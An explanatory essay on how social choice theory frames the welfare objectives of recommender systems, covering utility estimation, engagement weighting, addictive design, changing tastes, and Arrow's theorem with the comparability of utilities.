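# Social choice theory and the welfare objective of recommender systems

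## What it means to give a recommender a social welfare objective

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person, such as posts, songs, news articles, products or job adverts, from a stock too large to look through. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. Social choice theory, which developed in economics, studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It applies to recommenders because the company that runs one chooses a single ranking rule for everyone the system reaches, and there is seldom a rule that is best for all of them.

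### Policies, stakeholders and spillovers

At its simplest, a recommender is a scoring function. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, write it as f(u, i, R), where u is a user, i is an item and R is the record of past ratings, clicks and purchases. The system sorts items by the resulting score. A *recommender policy* is the whole rule, possibly random, that determines what each user sees from the available data on users, items and history. In the context of job sites, *Fast and Examination-agnostic Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (2023) distinguishes a deterministic policy, which gives each job seeker one ranked list of employers, from a stochastic policy, which assigns a probability to every possible list for each job seeker.

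A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests the policy affects. Abdollahpouri and colleagues consider consumers, who receive the recommendations, providers, who supply the items, and the platform. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) later added the people an item is about, such as a community that a news article describes, who may never open the app. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) advises designers to begin with the platform's staff, then interview consumers and providers, and to learn from all of them who else is upstream or downstream. Stakeholders' interests can diverge even in trivial cases. Zheng (2017), in *Multi-Stakeholder Recommendation*, gives the example of children who like cars. They may like a car advert, but they cannot buy a car, so the advertiser gains little from reaching them.

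It is less obvious that one user's recommendations affect other users. With jobs, every additional applicant lowers the others' chances. Songs have spillovers too, but these are slower, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that a music player can recommend a hit song to one listener without making it any worse or less available for the next.

What a recommender shows one person can affect others through its effect on creators. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, observe that items and their producers necessarily compete for attention, and that a slightly less relevant item can lose a disproportionate share of it because it is ranked lower. If the system shows a musician's work to too few listeners, the musician may give up, and the people who loved that music then lose it.

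The other route is the training data. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan explains that most major platforms predict a user's response to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. This method is called *collaborative filtering*. Every click therefore slightly affects what strangers see, and a large group can affect it substantially. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves, for one family of rating tables and learning systems, that majority users get one of their top items while minority users get an item that is merely popular.

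### The framework

Stray and colleagues borrow their answer to these conflicts from social choice theory. Each stakeholder has a utility function over the possible outcomes. A social welfare function combines the utilities into a single number. The designer then adopts the policy with the highest expected social welfare. In symbols:

choose π to maximise E[ W( u₁(o), u₂(o), …, uₙ(o) ) ]

Here π is the policy, o is the outcome it produces, uᵢ is stakeholder i's utility function, W is the social welfare function, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, arrive at the same formula from mechanism design, the part of economics that devises rules for self-interested participants.

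Each symbol stands for something the designer has to supply. The n is a list of stakeholders, and leaving someone off it means ignoring their utility. The *outcome* o includes everything that results from the policy, across all stakeholders, that any of them cares about. How much to include and how far ahead to look are already substantive choices. Boutilier and colleagues joke that if a listener's utility came from one song at a time, the best music service would play the favourite song on repeat forever. They also argue that a designer who wants to penalise filter bubbles must describe outcomes for the population as a whole. Whether two groups of readers ever see each other's news depends on both groups' feeds.

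The outcome of a policy is uncertain, because users may scroll past what they see and creators may change what they make. To calculate a policy's expected welfare, the designer also needs a predictive model that gives the probability of each outcome under that policy.

The utility function uᵢ assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for stakeholder i, or how good that stakeholder judges it to be. Estimating these numbers from ratings, behaviour or surveys is hard. Research on matching markets often defines utility directly instead. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026), for example, defines a person's utility as their expected number of successful matches with people on the other side of the market, and social welfare as the expected number of matches overall.

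That leaves W, which sets how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. It usually presupposes an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that the gain is larger or smaller than the loss, or that one person is better off than the other. Click logs do not contain that judgement. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that the framework offers no guidance on which trade-offs are right. They value it because it makes designers spell out trade-offs they would otherwise leave to chance.

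Stray and colleagues add that the formula can express virtually any criterion, including penalties for addictive use and fairness across individuals. Nearly any policy is therefore optimal under some choice of utilities and W, so readers learn almost nothing from a company's statement that its feed maximises social welfare unless the company also discloses the utilities and W it used.

### Two job seekers and two jobs

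Suppose Ana and Ben are looking for work, and there are two vacancies, P and Q, with one place each. The recommender shows each of them one advert, and they apply for the job they see. If both apply for the same job, the employer picks one of them at random. Job P is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben, job Q is worth 5 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and having no job is worth 0 to either. Suppose also that these values are comparable between Ana and Ben. For simplicity, the example leaves out the employers' welfare.

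| Ana sees | Ben sees | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Expected sum | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | (10, 0) or (0, 6), equally likely | 8 | 0 |
| P | Q | (10, 2) | 12 | 2 |
| Q | P | (5, 6) | 11 | 5 |
| Q | Q | (5, 0) or (0, 2), equally likely | 3.5 | 0 |

Ana and Ben both prefer job P. A system that picks each user's favourite job separately will show P to both, and one of them will end up with nothing. If the welfare objective W is the sum of their utilities, the best policy shows P to Ana and Q to Ben. If W is the utility of whoever is worse off, the best policy shows Q to Ana and P to Ben. Only W differs between the two calculations. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies does not help, because it scores the average of the two and so never beats the better one.

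Under either W, somebody sees the job they like less. Abdollahpouri and colleagues treat this as the distinguishing feature of a multistakeholder recommender. A system that serves only the user should never score an item below one the user likes less, but a system that also accounts for other interests can.

The position of the E in the formula also matters, since it tells the designer to compute welfare for each complete outcome and then average the results. When both see P, Ana can expect 5 on average and Ben 3, so the smaller average is 3. But the expected minimum is 0, because in each of the two possible outcomes one of them has no job. Averaging first would therefore rank this policy above showing P to Ana and Q to Ben (3 against 2), while the formula ranks it below (0 against 2). With a sum, the order of the two steps makes no difference, which may be why papers that add up utilities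 can be imprecise about it.

### Names for the rule and for the total

The literature uses overlapping names for W and the number it produces. Stray and colleagues call the number social welfare, or a "societal utility". The second name is awkward because they also let a single user's utility include societal values, such as a wish that vendors be treated fairly. Boutilier and colleagues call W a *social choice function*. Their footnote adds that a function of this form is also called a social welfare function, and that it yields a choice once someone picks the highest-scoring option.

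Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose work set the agenda for modern social choice theory, used "social welfare function" for a different kind of rule, one that takes a ranking of the options from each person and returns one ranking for society (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. In the job example, his rule would use the fact that Ana ranks the second row of the table above the third and Ben does the opposite, but not the scores of 10 and 6 that could break the tie. His impossibility theorem concerns rules of this kind, so it does not apply directly to a W that takes comparable numbers.

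From here on, *social welfare function* means a rule that turns all stakeholders' utilities into one number, and *social welfare* means that number. *Collective ranking rule* means a rule of Arrow's kind. *Local utility* is the part of a stakeholder's utility that depends only on what that stakeholder gets. *Societal utility* is a term in a utility function that depends on what happens to others or to the population as a whole, and it never refers to social welfare itself.

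### What ranking by predicted engagement maximises

Few platforms, if any, optimise for the whole population in this way. Boutilier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most recommenders of any importance optimise for one user at a time and for the near term. These systems usually predict *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time.

In the notes to the May release of its feed code, the social network X (2026) describes how it scores posts. A model uses the viewer's history to predict, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for actions such as blocking. Later steps lower the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the viewer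 does not follow. Because the sum runs over the possible actions of one viewer, it is closer to a rough estimate of that viewer's utility than to a social welfare function. It has no term for the interests of the post's author or of other viewers.

To see what welfare function the practice amounts to, write eᵢ for user i's predicted engagement with the list that user i sees. The platform picks each list to make eᵢ as large as possible. If eᵢ depends on nothing except user i's own list, then making every eᵢ as large as possible also makes their sum as large as possible. The practice therefore maximises

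W = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₘ

where m is the number of users, and creators, advertisers and people outside the platform have no term at all. This is a utilitarian welfare function, one that adds up utilities, with engagement standing in for utility. Boutilier and colleagues make the same point about systems that maximise users' expected affinity for the items they see.

Under the same assumption, that no user's list affects any other user, the same lists also maximise the smallest eᵢ and every other combination of the eᵢ that never falls when one of them rises. There are then no conflicts between users for W to resolve, and a platform can run for years without choosing a W. The assumption fails in the job example. Each user's favourite advert is P, but showing P to both gives a lower sum and a lower minimum than showing each a different job.

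The sum becomes explicit when one decision affects every user, as when engineers compare two versions of the whole system. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, describe the standard method. The evaluator computes a quality measure for every request in a test set, takes the mean, and prefers the system with the higher mean. Dividing by the number of requests does not change which system wins, so this is equivalent to comparing sums, except that a user with ten requests counts ten times as much as a user with one. Suppose a new version adds three minutes of watch time for each of nine users and takes twenty minutes from a tenth, with one request each. The mean rises by 0.7 minutes and the new version wins. That may be the right decision, but the mean alone does not show that one user lost out. Ekstrand and colleagues object to this,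 and also to the usual measures being limited to users and leaving out producers.

Platforms have a practical reason for working this way, beyond any indifference to everyone else. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, companies may well care about users' long-term happiness or about civic goals, but they have no good way to connect those goals to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Engagement gives them feedback on every post in the feed. A designer who wants to maximise social welfare has to replace that steady feedback with estimates of how good whole outcomes are for people, including some who never click on anything.

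## What a stakeholder's utility function is and how it is estimated

In the job example, Ana's utilities were 10 for job P, 5 for job Q and 0 for no job. Numbers like these can represent several different things, and how a designer may use them depends on what they represent.

### Four things that go by the name of utility

The least demanding kind of utility function is a *ranking*. Ana prefers job P to job Q and job Q to nothing, and any three numbers in that order represent this equally well. A designer can use them to find her best available option but cannot meaningfully average them. Suppose one policy gets Ana job Q for certain, while another gives her an even chance of job P or nothing. If the numbers for P, Q and nothing are 10, 9 and 0, the first policy averages 9 and the second 5. If they are 10, 1 and 0, the first averages 1 and the second 5. Both sets of numbers represent the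 same ranking, so the ranking cannot determine which policy is better for her.

*Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility* takes the missing information from choices between gambles. If we set no job at 0 and P at 10, we can ask Ana what chance of getting P, and no job otherwise, would be exactly as good to her as getting Q for certain. If she answers 50%, Q gets 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. Only the unit and zero point of u are arbitrary, so u and au + b describe the same choices whenever a is above zero.

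Averages and comparisons of differences are now meaningful. On every permitted scale, Ana's step from nothing to Q is as large as her step from Q to P. "P is twice as good as Q" is still meaningless, because adding 100 to every number turns 10 and 5 into 110 and 105. The procedure also doesn't connect Ana's unit to Ben's. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten changes none of his choices, but giving job P to him rather than to Ana then produces the larger sum of utilities.

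Stray and colleagues motivate utility functions with the idea that people can say which of several situations they would prefer. Those preferences yield only a ranking, which is not enough to calculate the expected welfare that Stray and colleagues want to maximise.

A *measure of well-being* is meant to show how well someone's life is going. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists in pleasant experience, in getting what one wants, or in goods such as friendship and knowledge that count whether or not one wants them. On any of these views, people's choices can differ from what would be best for their own well-being. A parent may take a worse job for a child's sake, and a cautious person may refuse a gamble that would leave them better off on average. If well-being is measured by a survey with answers from 0 to 10, the answers can rank one person's days, provided that person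 uses the scale consistently. Averaging the answers also assumes that going from 3 to 4 is as large a change in well-being as going from 8 to 9.

A *predicted engagement score* allows the most arithmetic. A 6% chance of a click is twice a 3% chance, and adding up the probabilities for a million users gives the expected number of clicks. The same arithmetic is valid for utility only if a click is worth the same amount whenever it happens and whoever makes it, and click data cannot confirm that.

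### Items, sequences and ends

Recommenders usually treat the recommended item as the outcome and give each item a score, but adding these scores cannot represent a preference for variety. Suppose a listener has time for two songs and would rather hear one jazz song and one folk song than two of either. Let j be the score of a jazz song and f the score of a folk song. The mix beats two jazz songs only if j + f > 2j, which means f > j, but it beats two folk songs only if j > f, and both cannot be true. The utility function therefore has to be defined over whole sequences, or at least include a term for the mix.

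Boutilier and colleagues describe other ways the value of a sequence can differ from the sum of its items' values. Hours of mediocre video may feel like a waste of time even though each clip was mildly enjoyable, and people can also become satiated. Harm can also build up. Stray and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be unobjectionable one at a time but bad for someone with an eating disorder who sees an endless stream of them. There are too many possible sequences to score each one separately. A catalogue of 1,000 songs yields 10³⁰ playlists of ten, so a designer has to assume some structure, such as item scores plus a bonus for variety.

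People often want an item only because it serves some further end. Boutilier and colleagues borrow the distinction between *means objectives* and *ends objectives* from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. A camera buyer who wants good pictures of children playing sport cares about the zoom only as far as it helps. Somebody may read the news to stay informed, or watch a series to have something to discuss with friends. The system records the purchase or the viewing, but not the end it served.

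An item's score can also leave out the burden of getting to it. A restaurant across town may suit a diner perfectly and still leave them worse off than the café next door. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define the utility of an outing as the benefit of the activity minus the disutility of travel, plus a random term. They propose two tests that a suggestion might have to pass, and the system recommends nothing if no suggestion passes. One test requires the probability that a suggestion's net utility is at least zero to exceed a threshold. The other limits expected regret, which is the shortfall from the user's best alternative. They describe that alternative as what the user would have chosen unaided, but their formula uses the best of all available activities, which is a stricter standard because people often miss the best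 option.

A creator's utility depends mostly on the audience they receive. Boutilier and colleagues note that a creator might value steady traffic or a varied audience as well as total engagement. A feed that delivers a million views in one day and none for the next month could therefore be worse for a creator than one that delivers fewer views spread evenly.

### Asking people

Ratings are the most familiar way of asking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, break a film rating into four parts:

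rating = film's general appeal + user's generosity with the scale + match between user and film + noise

How generously a user rates doesn't matter when a designer compares two of that user's ratings, but it does when the ratings come from different users, because four stars from a harsh critic may mean more than five from an easy one. The recommender can also bias ratings. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which showing people a predicted rating moved their own rating towards it.

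Pairwise questions ("which of these two do you prefer?") avoid the rating scale. The answers give a ranking, and statisticians get numbers from them by assuming that people choose with some randomness. In the common Bradley–Terry model,

probability of choosing a over b = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

so someone who picks a three times out of four has a utility gap of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. This gap measures how reliably the person prefers a, which need not be how strongly. Someone who always slightly prefers tea to coffee would get an infinite gap.

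Surveys can also ask people to make trade-offs. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and counted their interactions. It also had them divide a fixed budget of coins among kinds of content according to how much of each they wanted to see. It counted people as having a gap between behaviour and stated preference if they engaged with low-quality news after giving it at most one coin.

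The main drawback of questions is that people ignore them. The film site MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and members left 98.8% of the three million prompts unanswered. But the answers were informative. Chen and colleagues found 551 forecasts, from 277 members, where the member rated the film at least a day later. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding a member's forecast to all the information the recommenders used cut the squared prediction error by 26%.

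The members' advantage was less clear in ranking one member's films, which is the main task of a recommender. Members got 72% of pairs right and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable in this sample. The 551 cases are also only 2% of the forecasts collected, and they cover films that people went on to watch and rate. Still, the result is evidence that people know things about their tastes that their recorded behaviour does not contain. Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking users only when the expected improvement in recommendations outweighs the bother to them.

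### Weighing actions

Most people do not answer questions, so platforms mostly work from behaviour and must decide how much each action counts, such as a like relative to a reply. X published its weights in August 2026. Slashdot, quoting TechCrunch, reported that the release included the weight of each signal in the default feed. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weighted sum for each post includes about sixty predictions. In the release, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, sharing by copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234.

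If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the post's score from these three actions is 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.234, or about −0.08. The score is negative because the chance of a report subtracts more than the chances of a like and a reply add.

The company chooses these weights and changes them. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, written after the 2023 code release, reported that a reply was then worth 27 retweets. It is now worth five reposts. Users' enjoyment of replying probably didn't fall by four-fifths in three years, so the weights likely also reflect what the company wants to encourage and which formula does well in its tests.

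Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to derive the rates of exchange from data. They worked with Twitter notifications that point users to a tweet. Nobody observes whether a notification has value to the user, but users can press a button marked "See less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that users never press it on a notification they value, and called the button an *anchor* because it ties the other actions to value.

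A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose that 2% of users press the button after clicking on a notification they do not value. Each press then represents fifty clicked notifications without value. If 10,000 clicks come with 70 presses, about 3,500 of those notifications had no value, so the probability that a clicked notification has value is 65%. If 5,000 of the clicks led to a reply, and only 7 of those came with a press, then 350 had no value, and the probability of value given a reply is 93%. The calculation assumes that dissatisfied users are as likely to press the button after replying as after only clicking. The full method encodes such assumptions in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others.

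Using three days of data on millions of users, Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated these probabilities that a user valued a notification, given one action and averaging over the rest:

| Action | Probability of value |
|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.65 |
| Watching the video | 0.77 |
| Following a link in the tweet | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.93 |
| Turning notifications off | 0 |

The model also accounted for combinations of signals. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had come in through the notification on the phone's home screen (0.91), but weaker evidence if they were already in the app when they clicked (0.64).

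The results depend heavily on the diagram. In an earlier version, most actions lowered the probability of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt traced this to people opening a notification to see what it was before pressing the button, and they added that link. The correction is sensible, but it means that they chose the model partly because its results matched their expectations. They estimated rates like the 2% in the example by comparing notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by the algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the former and half of the latter. Because the model treats value as all or nothing, its output is the probability that a user values something at all, so a tweet that changes someone's life can score the same as one that is mildly amusing.

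### What users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured how far engagement ranking departs from what people say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

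The engagement ranking did slightly better than the chronological one on that question, by 0.06 standard deviations, but it did worse for political tweets, by 0.18. Its tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side (0.17). So the evidence that engagement ranking works against users' stated wishes is specific to politics. Over the whole feed, engagement ranking served those wishes about as well as showing the newest tweets.

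Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. They caution that a pool of twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, may contain few civil tweets from political opponents. A one-sided feed may also serve the individual reader best, in which case the objection to it has to rest on its effects on other people.

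More recent work on X supports the same conclusion. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values and compared the algorithmic feed with posts from accounts they followed. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values, because people engage more with what they disagree with. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no correlation between a feed's ranking by engagement and its ranking by values that users had chosen. Neither finding shows that users would be better off with the value-based feed, since they may have good reason to read posts that offend their values, for instance to learn what their opponents think.

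### Impulses and considered wishes

One explanation for the gap, proposed in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), is that clicks and viewing time over-represent quick emotional reactions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

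In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to leave. The considered self gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could be doing instead.

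A session therefore has two phases. The considered self is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which is a loss of W:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If expected utility would be negative, the considered self does not open the app in the first place. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the formulas give:

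| p | Expected items viewed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| higher | 0 | 0 |

If a platform makes its content steadily more tempting and tracks only session length, it sees engagement double and then collapse as the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. If the platform instead raises v and q while p stays at zero, both session length and utility rise. The platform therefore cannot tell from longer sessions alone whether the user is better off.

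Content can also become more valuable as it becomes more tempting. If v rises from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, with the other numbers unchanged, utility rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 near p = 0.68. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.95, where utility has fallen to zero. A designer who removed all tempting content would therefore make the user worse off.

The platform in this model aims only at its users' good, but it fails because it treats their behaviour as their preference. Changing its motive or business model would therefore not be enough to fix it, though better evidence might be. In the model, the considered self decides whether to open the app, so return visits provide information that session length does not, although people who open apps out of habit weaken that signal. The model also assumes that the considered self is right, but it may be wrong when someone plans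 to read economics every evening and has a better time with comedy. The MovieLens results are mildly reassuring on this point, since people predicted fairly accurately what they would enjoy.

### Addiction, lowered expectations and changed tastes

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the urge to consume one more item from addiction, in which past consumption changes what it is like to consume later or to go without. Suppose an evening with an app is worth 6 to someone and an evening without it is worth 5. After a year of heavy use, the values are 4 and 1. The preference for the app has tripled, from a gap of 1 to a gap of 3, yet both kinds of evening are worse than before. Clicks measure only the gap, and so does asking which evening the person would prefer tonight. The best reply for a defender of utility functions is that the function should range over whole histories instead of single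 evenings. The year that led to addiction then scores badly, even though each evening's choice was the better one available at the time. The data for such a function are harder to collect, because someone has to compare the history that led to addiction with one that didn't, preferably when the craving is weak.

People may also want little because they have learned to expect little. Philosophers call such wants *adaptive preferences*. Suppose a job site has only ever shown a care worker badly paid posts nearby. She rates them four stars out of five and no longer looks at anything else. Judged by her ratings and behaviour, the system is doing well. The site can test whether her preference survives a real alternative by showing her some better posts that she could get, telling her what they involve, and seeing what she does. This is better than replacing her judgement with the designer's, which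 would be condescending, and coming to terms with real limits is often wise. If she still prefers the nearby posts, the designer has no ground to overrule her. The test works less well where the better option does not exist yet, since the site has nothing to show her.

The recommender may also create the preferences by which it is later judged. There is good evidence that recommendations influence people's expectations. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment on MovieLens in which they changed what members expected of films and, as a result, what members watched. Some of this effect may reflect learning about films rather than a change of taste, a distinction Boutilier and colleagues also draw. The evidence that recommenders change people's tastes is weaker. Stray and colleagues list several simulations in which recommenders pushed users' preferences towards extremes, but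 simulated users change in whatever way the programmer specifies. A comparison with Twitter users randomly assigned a chronological feed found that the algorithm reduced consumption of more extreme political material.

The possibility that a recommender changes its users' tastes creates a problem for the framework. Suppose that in January a reader values essays at 8 and celebrity clips at 4. Policy A shows essays, and the reader's tastes stay the same. Policy B shows clips until, by December, the reader values clips at 9 and essays at 3. Judged by the tastes each policy produces, B wins by 9 to 8. Judged by January's tastes, A wins by 8 to 4. Maximising satisfaction at the end of the year therefore rewards a system for changing the reader's tastes if clips are easier to supply. The 9-to-8 comparison is also suspect because it assumes that the reader's two utility functions share a scale,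 as a comparison between two people's utilities would.

Using only January's tastes would prevent this, but it would also give the system no credit for introducing someone to opera. A more promising approach is to count the change of taste as part of the outcome and ask readers whether they would like to become someone who prefers clips, given how that would happen. Many people would welcome a new taste for opera but not for clips. The designer should ask in January, before the feed can influence the answer, because readers whose tastes have already changed may approve of whatever happened to them.

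## Arrow's theorem, Harsanyi's theorem and the case for adding utilities

A designer who estimates Ana's utility function accurately still cannot determine from it whether her gain from getting job P outweighs Ben's loss. That requires an interpersonal comparison, and from the 1930s economists came to believe that such comparisons had no scientific basis. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, quotes the economist Lionel Robbins: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows how limited the basis for collective decisions is without these comparisons. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published what is now the best-known argument for adding utilities.

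### Arrow's conditions

Suppose a platform has to choose one of three ranking policies for all its users. Policy A favours posts by friends, B favours news and C favours video. The platform knows how each user ranks the three policies and nothing else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, Arrow's conditions on a collective ranking rule are these:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might turn out to have (*unrestricted domain*).
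- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (*social ordering*).
- If everyone strictly prefers A to B, it ranks A above B (*weak Pareto*, or unanimity).
- Its ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where anyone places C (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- There is no person whose strict preferences it follows whatever everyone else wants (*non-dictatorship*).

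Arrow proved that with at least three options, and at least two but not infinitely many people, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails the condition of social ordering. Suppose the platform has three users:

| User | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Users 1 and 3 prefer A to B, users 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and users 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. If the platform holds a vote between two policies and then a vote between the winner and the third, the order of the votes decides the result. C wins if A faces B first, A wins if B faces C first, and B wins if C faces A first.

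Sen points out that cycles are especially likely when people are dividing something and each wants a larger share. If three creators vote on how to divide 90 promoted slots, an equal split of 30 each loses to (45, 45, 0), which loses to (65, 0, 25), which loses to the equal split.

### Why the conditions force a dictator

The proof starts with a *decisive* group and shrinks it to one person. A group is decisive if, for every pair of options, the rule adopts its members' preference whenever they agree, whatever everyone else prefers. The group of all users is decisive by unanimity.

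A group that can impose its preference on one pair of policies against everyone else's opposition can do so on every pair. Suppose a group can get A ranked above B when everybody outside it prefers B. If the members rank the policies A, B, C and everybody else puts B first, the rule ranks A above B by assumption, and B above C because everyone prefers B to C. It must then rank A above C, because rankings are transitive. The people outside the group may have A and C in either order, so by independence the group can get A above C whatever the others prefer. The same reasoning extends to every other pair, so the group is decisive.

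A decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. The proof splits the group into a left part and a right part and gives everyone the rankings from the voting cycle. The left part ranks the policies A, B, C, the right part B, C, A, and everyone outside the group C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. If it also ranks A above C, the left part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers C to A. Otherwise, A is no higher than C and therefore below B, so the right part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers A to B. A group that prevails alone on one pair is decisive on every pair, so whichever part prevailed is decisive. Repeating the split on each smaller decisive group eventually leaves one decisive person, who is the dictator.

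Many voting rules avoid this by giving up independence. The Borda count gives each option points for its place on each person's list. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. If three users rank the policies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A gets 6 points and B gets 7. Now suppose those two users change their ranking to B, A, C. A gets 8 points and B still gets 7, so A overtakes B although every user still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

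Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, defends the Borda count as an estimate of the sum of utilities. Someone who wants to add utilities but knows only rankings has no reason to think the difference in utility between one pair of neighbouring options is larger than between another, and may as well treat all the differences as equal. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a machine learning model that scores options also ranks them by their Borda scores when it is fitted to many people's pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

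### What becomes possible with comparisons

Sen attributes Arrow's impossibility result to the limited information that Arrow's rules use. Ana's and Ben's opposed rankings, for example, do not show who has more at stake. Sen also faults voting as a measure of welfare because people who do not vote have no influence on the result.

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility survives when each ranking is replaced with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, unless utilities are comparable between people. The function's unit and zero point are arbitrary, so the difference in Ana's utility between Q and P has meaning only relative to another difference, such as the one between no job and Q. Under independence, the rule cannot use that third option when it ranks P and Q.

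Roberts sets out which rules become available when utilities can be compared between people. He identifies which changes to the utility numbers preserve their meaningful information, and admits only rules that give the same ranking after any of those changes.

| What is comparable between people | Rules that satisfy the other conditions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Gains and losses | Weighted sums, or the plain sum if everyone counts alike |
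| Levels | The utility of one person or position, such as the worst-off |
| Both | A wider family that includes the sum and the worst-off |

The job example shows why. Giving P to Ana and Q to Ben produces utilities of (10, 2), while giving Q to Ana and P to Ben produces (5, 6). If only gains and losses are comparable, adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities changes nothing of substance, and the pairs become (10, 102) and (5, 106). The sum is still higher when Ana gets P, now by 112 to 111. But a rule that maximises the lower utility would switch from giving P to Ben, by 5 to 2, to giving it to Ana, by 10 to 5, so its choice would depend on an arbitrary number.

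If only levels are comparable, the sum no longer gives a consistent ranking. Replacing every utility with its square root does not change who is better off than whom, but it changes which option has the larger sum. Before the change, giving P to Ana had the larger sum, by 12 to 11. Afterwards, giving it to Ben does, by 4.69 to 4.58. The lower of the two utilities is still greater when Ben gets P, by 2.24 to 1.41. Level comparisons alone allow rules that rank options by the utility of the person in any fixed position, including the best-off or the middle. To single out the worst-off position, Roberts also requires that everyone counts alike and that people with lower utility get at least as much weight as people with higher utility.

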